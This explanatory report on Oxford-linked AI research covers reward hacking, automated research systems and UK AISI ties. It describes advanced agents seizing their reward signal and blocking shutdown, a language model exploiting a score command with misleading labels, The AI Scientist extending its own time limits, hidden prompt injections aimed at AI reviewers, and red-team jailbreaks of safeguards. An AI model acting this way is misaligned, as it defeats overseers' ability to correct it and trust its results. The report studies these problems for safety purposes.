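More training of the same kind can't show whether the reward depends on the house being clean or on the signal itself, because a clean house and a 1 always occur together. The robot could test this by sending itself a 1 while the house is dirty. If the 1 arrives, the result matches what the signal hypothesis predicts. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the idea that what mattered was sending the reward.

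The argument needs six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to an agent that takes control of its reward:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, so it will consider the signal hypothesis.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes running experiments that are worth their cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the world hypothesis.
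4. The experiment is cheap, whichever hypothesis is right.
5. An agent with enough possible actions probably has some way to take control of the signal.
6. The agent can probably beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The agent doesn't have to think the signal hypothesis is likely. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of 10%, earns 0.8 points an hour by cleaning, and could earn 1 point an hour by controlling the signal. Over 10,000 hours, the expected gain from control is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 200 points. An experiment that takes an hour away from cleaning loses 0.8 points.

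After taking control, the agent would gain by preventing anyone from switching it off or restoring the original signal. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Their claim goes further than Osborne's public warnings.

Some of the assumptions are weaker than others. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that a simple system with restricted actions may have no way to intervene, although an advanced system with internet access could have many. The third assumption is also doubtful, because nobody knows which of the two hypotheses a neural network's training would favour.

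Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies and raise concerns about each. One is myopia, in which the agent considers only immediate rewards, so it sees no value in an experiment whose reward comes later. Another is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. Both make elaborate schemes less likely but limit how useful the agent can be.

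### Do trained systems aim at reward?

Critics of this argument reply that AI agents don't have to tamper with their reward. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists this question among its topics.

In basic reinforcement learning, reward only adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. If the cleaning robot never touched the camera during training, it was never rewarded for doing so, and no update made it more likely to try. It may have learned to value clean floors, or it may have learned only habits that happen to produce them.

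This is a strong reply to the claim that every system trained with rewards will tamper with them. It also shows that the diagrams differ from real systems, because a control incentive describes what an optimal agent could gain, and a trained robot might never discover how to gain it.

The reply is weaker against an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the highest. If its predictions are accurate, it can work out that blocking the camera would raise its reward without ever having done it. The reply also doesn't cover a system that stumbles on tampering during training, because the reward will then reinforce it. A useful test would give agents a way to alter their reward that they never had in training. Agents that had only learned habits should ignore it unless it resembled something they had met in training.

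### When is a reward hackable?

Designers can also get bad results when nobody touches the camera, because the reward they wrote is an imperfect substitute, or proxy, for what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave what they describe as the first formal definition of this problem. Joar Skalse was at Oxford, and his co-authors were in Montreal and Cambridge.

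A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π according to the proxy, and J₂(π) its true value. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

For example, suppose the cleaning robot has three policies:

| Policy | Proxy | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the dust | 2 | 3 |
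| Sweep it under the rug | 3 | 2 |

Moving from the first policy to the second improves both scores. Moving from the second to the third raises the proxy score from 2 to 3 but lowers the true score from 3 to 2, so this proxy is hackable.

A proxy reward can be imperfect without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, the robot can't raise its proxy score by switching to a set of rooms the owner values less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would value twice as much.

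But the safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Compare always cleaning the kitchen with cleaning the attic half the time:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean only the attic, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy now gives the worse policy a higher score. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, any proxy can be hacked in this way unless it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A proxy that gives every policy the same score can't be used to choose between them.

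The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current state and action rather than the whole history. The set of policies must also include a continuous range in every direction, as it does when the agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions. The theorem still holds when the set is limited to policies that nearly maximise the proxy. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

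A proxy reward can be hackable without ever being hacked. The definition counts any reversal, however small, even when a policy with a terrible proxy score would do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while it learns to wash dishes, a possibility that designers don't need to worry about missing. They accept that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a different one. It also argues that a bad result isn't necessarily reward hacking if the proxy was poor to begin with.

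The theorem is still a good reason not to trust a reward just because it looks like a reasonable simplification. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the policies an agent can choose or how hard it optimises. They also suggest checking a learned policy before using it.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Five of the six authors, including Skalse, were at Oxford. They generated small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with random true rewards and proxies that resembled them to different degrees, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward eventually fell below its peak.

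That figure shows that the effect is common even in examples that weren't constructed to produce it. It isn't an estimate for real AI systems, since real designers don't choose rewards at random, and it counts every fall, however small.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Suppose a robot can spend up to ten hours cleaning. Each hour in the attic is truly worth 1 point and each hour in the kitchen 2, but the proxy swaps these values.

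| Stage | Attic hours | Kitchen hours | Proxy | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ten hours run out | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Further optimisation | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first the robot raises the proxy fastest by adding hours in both rooms, two in the attic for each one in the kitchen, and the true reward rises too. Once it has used all ten hours, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from the kitchen to the attic, which is worse for the owner.

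They also propose a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should end when:

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy

Here the proxy reward is (2, 1), with length 2.24, and the true reward is (1, 2). The angle between them is about 37°, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. The first stage gains 2.24 proxy points per unit of distance. The second gains only 0.71, which is below the threshold, so training stops after the first stage, at 13.3 true points. This avoids the fall in true reward, but the best plan, ten hours in the kitchen, would be worth 20.

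In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall. But it often stopped too soon, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. It also needs a reliable limit on how wrong the proxy is. If the designer's estimate of θ is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

### Likelihood hacking

Jacek Karwowski later studied reward hacking by a language model. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026), Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights to write small statistical programs. Four of the five authors were in Oxford's computer science department, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme supported the work.

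Each program had to explain three yes/no results, such as three coin tosses. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that its own program reported for those results. Three tosses have eight possible outcomes. If a program reports their probabilities correctly, they add up to 1, so none can exceed 1 and the reward can't exceed 0.

A program for a fair coin gives each outcome a probability of 1/8, for a reward of −2.08. The programming language, PyMC, has a command that adds any number to the score. If the program adds 10, the reward becomes 7.92, which corresponds to a "probability" of about 2,750, even though the program explains the tosses no better than before. Because each program computes its own score, the model is writing part of its reward process.

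The researchers trained the model twice, with 800 programs requested at each step.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs that used the score-adding command | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs that reached the limit of 20 | 5 | 12 |

In both runs, the researchers checked eight programs at step 5 and found one whose probabilities didn't add up to 1. An automatic check of programs from seven untrained models found exploits of any kind in fewer than 1% of them. Some of the trained model's programs labelled the extra term "regularisation", the name of a legitimate statistical technique.

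This is good evidence that training can very quickly lead a model to exploit a flaw in its reward, but such exploits were still rare. Fewer than one in 250 valid programs received an impossible reward. The instructions also listed the score-adding command as permitted, so the model didn't have to discover it. The experiment doesn't show that the model aimed at reward. It may only have repeated code that earlier updates had reinforced, even if the misleading labels look deliberate.

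Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues propose preventing the problem in the programming language itself. Their safe language has three main restrictions:

- A program must use each data point exactly once to compute its score.
- It can't add arbitrary numbers to the score.
- It can't add two distributions together in a way that makes the total probability exceed 1.

They prove that the probabilities reported by any program that can be written in this language add up to 1. The program whose probabilities match the real ones then gets the highest average score on new data, so optimising the score is safe again. Restricting programs to this language follows the advice to limit the available policies.

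Practical versions give weaker assurance. A checker for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted an honest program, but these exploits came from the highest-scoring programs and mostly relied on the score-adding command. A checker based on another language, Stan, ran during 12 steps of training and penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned the forbidden command. An earlier abstract, in OATML's *Natural Language Processing*, claimed that the Stan version prevents likelihood hacking during training, but the later paper claims only that the checkers rejected every family of exploit the researchers had found.

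The restrictions also exclude some honest models. Of 1,163 existing Stan models, 62% were compatible with the safe version with minor changes or none, and the researchers expect two additions to the language to raise this to 79.5%. A similar fix would be much harder for the cleaning robot, because nobody has a rule for a clean house as exact as the rule that probabilities must add up to 1.

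## Can AI systems do research on their own?

AI systems can carry out small machine learning studies from first idea to finished paper, but their results are unreliable and people still do important parts of the work. Jakob Foerster's lab, FLAIR, helped build one of the best-known systems, The AI Scientist. A study from Yarin Gal's group suggests that elaborate methods for searching through ideas often add little and how people set up a problem matters more.

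### New to an observer, but learnable

A system that does research has to keep finding new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. The group, at Google DeepMind, defines both by how well the observer can predict the outputs. Let E(t, T) be her expected error when she has seen the first t outputs and predicts output number T:

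- The outputs are novel if there is always a later output, T′, that is harder to predict: E(t, T′) > E(t, T).
- They are learnable if seeing more of them helps: E(t′, T) < E(t, T) whenever t′ is later than t but before T.

A television that shows random noise fails the first test, because the viewer soon knows the odds of every pattern. If it keeps switching between unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the second, because earlier channels don't help her predict the next one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo passes both, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its games played better against it. But it could only make discoveries about Go.

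### Choosing what to practise

FLAIR approached open-endedness through automatic curricula, in which a program keeps choosing new levels for an agent to train on. Many of these programs look for levels with high regret:

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

The return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counted for less. If the best possible return on a level is 10 and the agent gets 4, the regret is 6. Regret is 0 on levels the agent has mastered and on impossible levels, so choosing levels by regret should direct training to those where the agent can improve.

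However, calculating regret for a complicated level requires knowing the best way to play it, which is what the agent is trying to learn. One common estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved so far. If that is 5 in the example, the estimated regret is about 1 instead of 6.

In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues at Oxford, including Foerster and Nick Hawes, tested two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. Neither reliably picked out levels the agent could solve only sometimes, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The estimates were at fault, because true regret worked well where the researchers could compute it.

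They proposed scoring each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level it solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. Agents trained this way did better than those trained with earlier methods in four test environments, including on the levels where each agent did worst. The method needs a clear test of success and thousands of extra trial runs, which take little computation in a fast simulator, but research tasks rarely have a clear test or a fast simulator.

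### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, used a language model's judgement instead to decide what was worth investigating. Chris Lu worked at both FLAIR and Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and Foerster was one of three senior advisers. People give the system a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. It then goes through four stages:

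1. **Idea.** A language model proposes studies and adds them to a growing archive. It scores each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to discard ideas that are too similar to existing work.
2. **Experiment.** A coding assistant changes the program and runs up to five rounds of experiments. If a run fails or takes too long, the assistant receives the error message and gets up to four more attempts.
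3. **Paper.** The system fills in a conference template from its notes and graphs, and looks for references.
4. **Review.** GPT-4o writes five reviews and combines them into a decision.

The system turned 154 ideas in three areas of machine learning into 83 papers when it used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the four models tested. Lu and colleagues estimate that each paper cost $10 to $15. The average review score in each area was between 3.4 and 4.1, and the best paper scored 6, which is about the score of an accepted paper at NeurIPS.

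Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the system's papers. The main numbers matched the experimental records, but the text described an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" and named the wrong computer chips. The researchers compare the system to an early-stage researcher and advise readers to treat its papers as hints of promising ideas.

### The workshop paper

A later version needs no starting program. It tries many variations of an experiment, attempts to repair some that fail, and builds on the most promising ones that work. In 2025, Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as they describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, March 2026). The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

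One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the first paper, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

This shows that a paper written entirely by AI can pass peer review, but the standard was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of its three papers met the main conference's standard. People also picked the most promising results at each stage, although they didn't edit them. Without that help, the system's success rate would probably have been lower than one in three.

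Another company, Autoscience Institute, has had a similar result. Reviewers for a 2025 AI conference accepted three of four papers that its system Carl produced with varying amounts of human help, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

### Independent tests

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the 2024 version themselves. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy that recommendation systems use, and found problems at every stage:

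- The system labelled well-known techniques as novel, because its literature search relied on simple keywords.
- Five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors.
- One experiment meant to save energy used more computing resources and reported better accuracy instead.
- Several papers contained invented numbers, and the median paper cited only five sources.

They compared the papers to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", but considered the system a significant advance. Each paper cost $6 to $15 and took about 3.5 hours of human work.

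Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o, which had finished only 45 papers from 154 ideas in the developers' own tests. A better model might have failed less often, but it would not necessarily have fixed the novelty check, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 had classified 146 of its own 154 ideas as novel.

Two papers address how to judge such systems. *Position* (2026) warns that AI scientists can defend general claims that their own data contradict, which is a more serious version of the "3.3% improvement". *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares four research systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, by having several AI models review their papers. This makes large comparisons practical, but the results depend on how well the models review.

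### How much does elaborate search add?

Code evolution is a more limited form of automated research. A language model writes programs, a computer scores them, and the model then tries to improve on some of the earlier programs. OATML reported in a February 2026 post, "What matters for code evolution?", that simple methods matched or beat elaborate ones in three domains. The full paper, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), now covers four domains.

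The researchers tested two simple methods. In independent sampling, they asked a model for many programs and kept the best. In sequential sampling, they also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores.

| Task | Elaborate system | How the simple methods did |
|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling matched or beat it on 4, sequential on 6 |
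| Designing a series of model calls to solve competition mathematics | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | Independent sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve |
| Ten machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each | AIDE | Independent sampling matched or beat it on 2, sequential on 6 |
| Ten optimisation problems, with 50 programs for each | ShinkaEvolve | Both beat it on 8 |

In the second task, asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer did better than any design the search methods first selected. Those designs had scored well by luck on a small set of test questions. When the researchers retested the leading candidates more thoroughly, independent sampling found a design about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

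The way people described a problem often mattered more than the search method. In one mathematical problem, where lower values are better, the previous best was 0.3523, and every method improved it to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly twenty times as large as the first. Expert hints also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached its published result on another problem in all three runs with them but in only one of three without them.

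Gideoni and colleagues conclude that these systems are open-ended only in a "confined" sense, because people still choose what space the systems search. This is a strong reason not to credit a discovery to a complicated search method. But it isn't evidence that AI is bad at research, since the simple methods use language models too. AIDE and sequential sampling would each have won medals in five of the ten competitions.

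The comparison also has limits. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because the runs were expensive. AlphaEvolve, a closed system from Google DeepMind, found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, while both simple methods found 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. The language models in the mathematical tests date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at choosing for themselves how to describe a problem.

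### The Torr group's plans

The Torr Vision Group wants to automate research well beyond machine learning. Its AI-for-science programme covers drugs, new materials, a general AI scientist for any field, and an AI social scientist that would test ideas about people and institutions. Some of these systems would run experiments in physical laboratories or online. In July 2026 the group announced Chronos, the AI historian that Philip Torr's fellowship supported.

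The group says its prototypes have already discovered new algorithms and mathematical conjectures, but the page with this claim gives no references. The group also plans "certified safety constraints" to stop drug-discovery systems from proposing toxic compounds. Such a certificate would depend on a model that predicts toxicity correctly, and the model is most likely to be wrong about new compounds.

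### Code that nobody has checked

The AI Scientist runs code that no person has reviewed. In one run of the 2024 version, the code kept restarting itself until someone stopped it. Another run filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster.

Extending the time limit resembles reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the system had a goal of gaining more time or power. The coding assistant's job was to fix errors, and a longer limit is an obvious fix for a time-out. The behaviour is a problem whatever caused it, and engineers can prevent it by putting the timer where the system can't edit it.

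*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account that reproduces some of the code changes, says the system ran in a "controlled sandbox", an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The 2024 paper, however, says there was "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommends strict isolation, with limits on storage and internet access. Such limits have a drawback, because the same freedom let the system fix its developers' failure to create a folder for results.

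Isolating a system also helps less when the output itself is dangerous. Lu and colleagues warn that a similar system connected to an automated biology laboratory could create a new virus or poison before anyone intervened. Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design", so people can't list every dangerous result in advance. They argue that such systems must help people understand their output. If people can no longer learn from the results, they can't supervise the system, and by definition it is no longer open-ended for them.

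### Who reviews the papers?

At $15 each, 1,000 papers would cost $15,000. Both papers on The AI Scientist warn that such systems could overwhelm reviewers. According to Il Denaro's *“The AI Scientist”, dall’idea alla pubblicazione*, a *Nature* editorial called on universities, funders and publishers to plan for automated research.

Automated review would be a tempting response. The table compares the system's reviewers with human reviewers, treating the conference's decision as correct. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

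| | People | 2024 reviewer | Later reviewer, on papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 39% | 17% |

The automated reviewers have similar overall accuracy to people but are more lenient, which matters when many weak papers are submitted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions deserve acceptance. At these rates, people would accept 48 of them and 153 weak papers, while the later automated reviewer would accept 83 and 468 weak ones. The share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance would fall from 24% to 15%.

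Authors might also manipulate an automated reviewer. The 2024 version processes the raw text of a PDF, so someone could try to hide an instruction such as "recommend acceptance" in white letters, a form of prompt injection. Even an honest developer who trains a system to raise its review scores might end up with one that writes higher-scoring papers without doing better research.

### Could it speed up AI itself?

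The AI Scientist studies machine learning, so its discoveries could in principle improve the models that run it. Lu and colleagues found that its papers scored higher when it used newer models or more computing power. This possible cycle of better models and better research resembles the feedback loop that worries Maike Osborne.

The result is weak evidence that such a loop has begun, because the scores came from the team's own automated reviewer and the experiments were small. Gideoni and colleagues' results suggest that progress could also stall wherever people have to reformulate the problem. If AI systems learned to reformulate problems well, one of the main limits on the loop would disappear.

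### How the researchers defend the work

Foerster and his co-authors argue that automated research could greatly accelerate discovery, and that written papers let people check what a system has done. They say they released the 2024 version mainly to show what was possible and what might come soon. They got permission from the organisers and approval from an ethics board for the workshop experiment. They withdrew the successful paper because the field had no agreed rules for publishing such work. They want authors to label papers and reviews that AI has largely written.

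These were sensible precautions for one experiment, but they don't bind anyone else. The code for the 2024 version is public, and someone who wants more publications has little reason to label the papers as AI-generated. The claimed benefits also go far beyond the evidence. Sakana AI, which thanks Foerster for his contribution, writes that such systems could help cure all diseases if people develop them safely, but The AI Scientist has so far only run experiments on computers.

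Gal and his co-authors call more open-ended code evolution "an exciting avenue for future work". They ask researchers to compare new systems with simple ones and to disclose how much expert knowledge they supplied, which would make it easier to tell how much of a discovery came from the AI.

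## How close is Oxford to the UK AI Security Institute?

Oxford's closest tie to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is with the team that tests the safeguards of commercial models. An Oxford doctoral student leads the team and his supervisor advises it. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025.

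### Who has worked for both?

Yarin Gal joined the Frontier AI Taskforce as Research Director in September 2023 and kept his post at Oxford. The Taskforce's first progress report announced this and named no other research director (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, joined in early 2024 to lead research on AI's effects on society. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind at the same time (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). Two of the three research directors were then Oxford academics.

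It is unclear when Gal gave up the role. The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* web page still listed him as a research director in November 2025, but it used the institute's old name and may have been out of date. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute named Summerfield as Research Director and Irving as Chief Scientist on its website, and didn't mention Gal. A month later OATML described Gal as an expert adviser to AISI and a former research director of the Taskforce.

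Xander Davies has the closest ties to both institutions. He led AISI's red team in May 2026, with Irving and Gal as advisers, according to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Sub Team Lead*. He has also been a doctoral student in Gal's group since 2024. Gal co-wrote nine of the 13 papers listed in November 2026 on OATML's page *Xander Davies*. They include the studies of poisoned and filtered training data, and AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents refuse 110 malicious tasks and whether a jailbroken agent can still carry them out.

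OATML's pages credit both Gal and Davies with founding the safeguards team, Gal at the Taskforce and Davies at the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Both claims could be true if Gal started the research as a director and Davies then built the team. AISI was still advertising for team leaders in safeguards analysis in February 2024, so the team may have formed over several months.

Kobi Hackenburg, who worked with Summerfield on the persuasion experiments, also has posts at both institutions. Antony Declercq, formerly AISI's head of institutional strategy, is now a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*.

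AISI's leadership changed in the second half of 2026:

- In August Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, took charge of a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023.
- At the end of September Jade Leung stepped back as Chief Technology Officer and became Vice-Chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
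- By 30 November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were AISI's directors, as they signed themselves in a letter to the Prime Minister. In June it had had an interim director, Adam Beaumont.

These changes don't appear to have affected the posts of Gal, Summerfield or Davies. Burnikell had already worked with Gal and Davies on the paper about the public competition to hijack AI agents.

### Grants and doctoral places

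Government money for AI safety and security has reached Oxford through at least two programmes, and AISI runs only one of them.

| Programme | Size | Oxford's part | AISI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | 20 projects, up to £200,000 each | At least two projects | Funder |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) | £8.22 million | Ten doctoral students at first; share of the money undisclosed | Works alongside it |
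| Alignment Project | Over £27 million for about 60 projects | Unconfirmed | Leads it |

Adel Bibi leads one of the systemic safety projects, with Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi. They are developing ways to test and certify agents that operate a computer, which continues Bibi and Torr's work on images that hijack such agents. Nick Hawes leads the other with Ruth Chang, a philosopher in the Faculty of Law. They want AI systems to help people with hard choices, such as life-changing decisions in which neither option is clearly better. The system they want would help people structure the decision around their own priorities, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. An ordinary recommender would instead score each option and pick the higher one. The two grants together are worth at most £400,000, a tenth of the maximum for all 20 projects.

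LASR is a partnership between Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast, the company Plexal and several government bodies, including the intelligence agency GCHQ. At Oxford, it supports doctoral students in Computer Science, Engineering Science, Mathematics, Physics and Statistics. The university's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre will use LASR to study risks in AI supply chains, meaning the data, software and models that developers get from others. The centre's director, Sadie Creese, is also Davies's second supervisor. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* lists AISI's parent department as a partner, but not AISI itself. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would work alongside LASR, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

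The Alignment Project gives researchers grants, computing power, and mentoring from AISI scientists. It awarded its first grants in February 2026 to projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* doesn't name the recipients, so it doesn't show whether any Oxford projects received grants.

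### A safety case for safeguards

A general chatbot is hard to cover with a safety case like the one for an airport tug. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work on a narrower claim, that a model's safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. Davies is one of the six authors. Their argument has four steps:

1. The developer's red team tries to get past the safeguards, and estimates how much effort this takes.
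2. The developer puts that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the extra effort discourages misuse. Uplift is the help that people get from the AI beyond what they could do without it.
3. While the model is in use, the developer keeps updating the estimate and responds if the risk rises.
4. The developer combines this evidence into an argument that the risk is low.

A very simple uplift model might look like this:

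extra successes per year = N × S(t) × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of people who would misuse the AI if it had no safeguards, and S(t) is the share of them who would persist if getting past the safeguards took t days. Their chance of success is p₁ with the AI's help and p₀ without it.

Suppose 1,000 people a year want help with a fraud that succeeds 3% of the time with the AI and 1% without it, and that half of those remaining give up after every ten days of effort.

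| Days needed to get past the safeguards | Share who persist | Extra frauds per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 30 | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 0.3 |

If the developer will accept one extra fraud a year, the safeguards must take at least 43 days or so to defeat. Suppose they took 60 days to defeat at launch, but only 10 days in a later test. The predicted number of frauds rises from 0.3 to 10, and the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before any of those frauds happen. Reporting only that "our red team found a jailbreak" wouldn't help the developer make that decision, because it doesn't show whether the weakness took an afternoon or two months to find.

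The model's results also depend heavily on its assumptions. If half the remaining fraudsters give up every 20 days instead of every ten, safeguards that take 60 days to defeat allow 2.5 extra frauds a year, eight times as many as before. Red teaming can't correct a wrong assumption about fraudsters' persistence, because it only measures how strong the safeguards are. The effort needed can also fall from 60 days to minutes for everyone else if one person finds a way through and publishes it.

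It is also difficult to estimate how much effort a criminal would need from how much a red team needed. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Most people would probably need much longer than a team of specialists, but a well-funded criminal group might not. Clymer and colleagues present their approach as one path to a rigorous argument rather than the only one, which seems right for a method that depends so much on guesses about attackers.

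In their example, the developer tests its own safeguards. A company that wants to release a product has a reason to report that its safeguards took a long time to defeat, so an outside team's estimate would be more convincing. AISI can provide one if its testers are independent.

### What the overlap makes possible

The best argument for sharing researchers is that very few people can do this work. When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, the department employed one researcher in advanced AI, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had over 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth called such researchers some of the hardest people in the world to hire. The government let Gal keep his professorship, so it didn't have to persuade him to leave Oxford, and Oxford kept the head of one of its main machine learning groups. The argument is weaker now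 that AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

AISI also has access that universities lack, testing models before their release and receiving privileged information from companies about how they develop them. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Bibi and Torr need grant money to buy access even to publicly available commercial models. An academic who works part-time at AISI can learn which problems occur in the newest systems and study them at Oxford. But that benefit goes mainly to people with posts at both, and there is little sign that their Oxford colleagues share AISI's early access.

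AISI can also publish faster. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots took far longer to appear, although a trial with people is bound to be slower than a technical test. Still, safety findings are much more useful to developers before they release a model.

### How independent is AISI?

The Taskforce's stated purpose was to have a neutral third party test AI systems, so that companies didn't assess their own. Oxford's closeness to AISI has become more important as the government gives AISI a larger role. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered companies independent evaluation by AISI, and opened its expertise to other countries, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published after he appeared before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. A month earlier, Taylor (2026) had asked in *The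 UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

AISI can't approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, and it relies on companies to cooperate. A company that disliked its findings might offer less access next time. AISI also helps companies strengthen the safeguards it tests, so it may be judging its own advice. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support the project.

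There is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced AISI. It reports major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In its November letter to Burnham, it said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Companies that sell such systems would not welcome that conclusion. But the letter is a general warning, and publishing a damaging result about one company's new model just before its release would take more courage.

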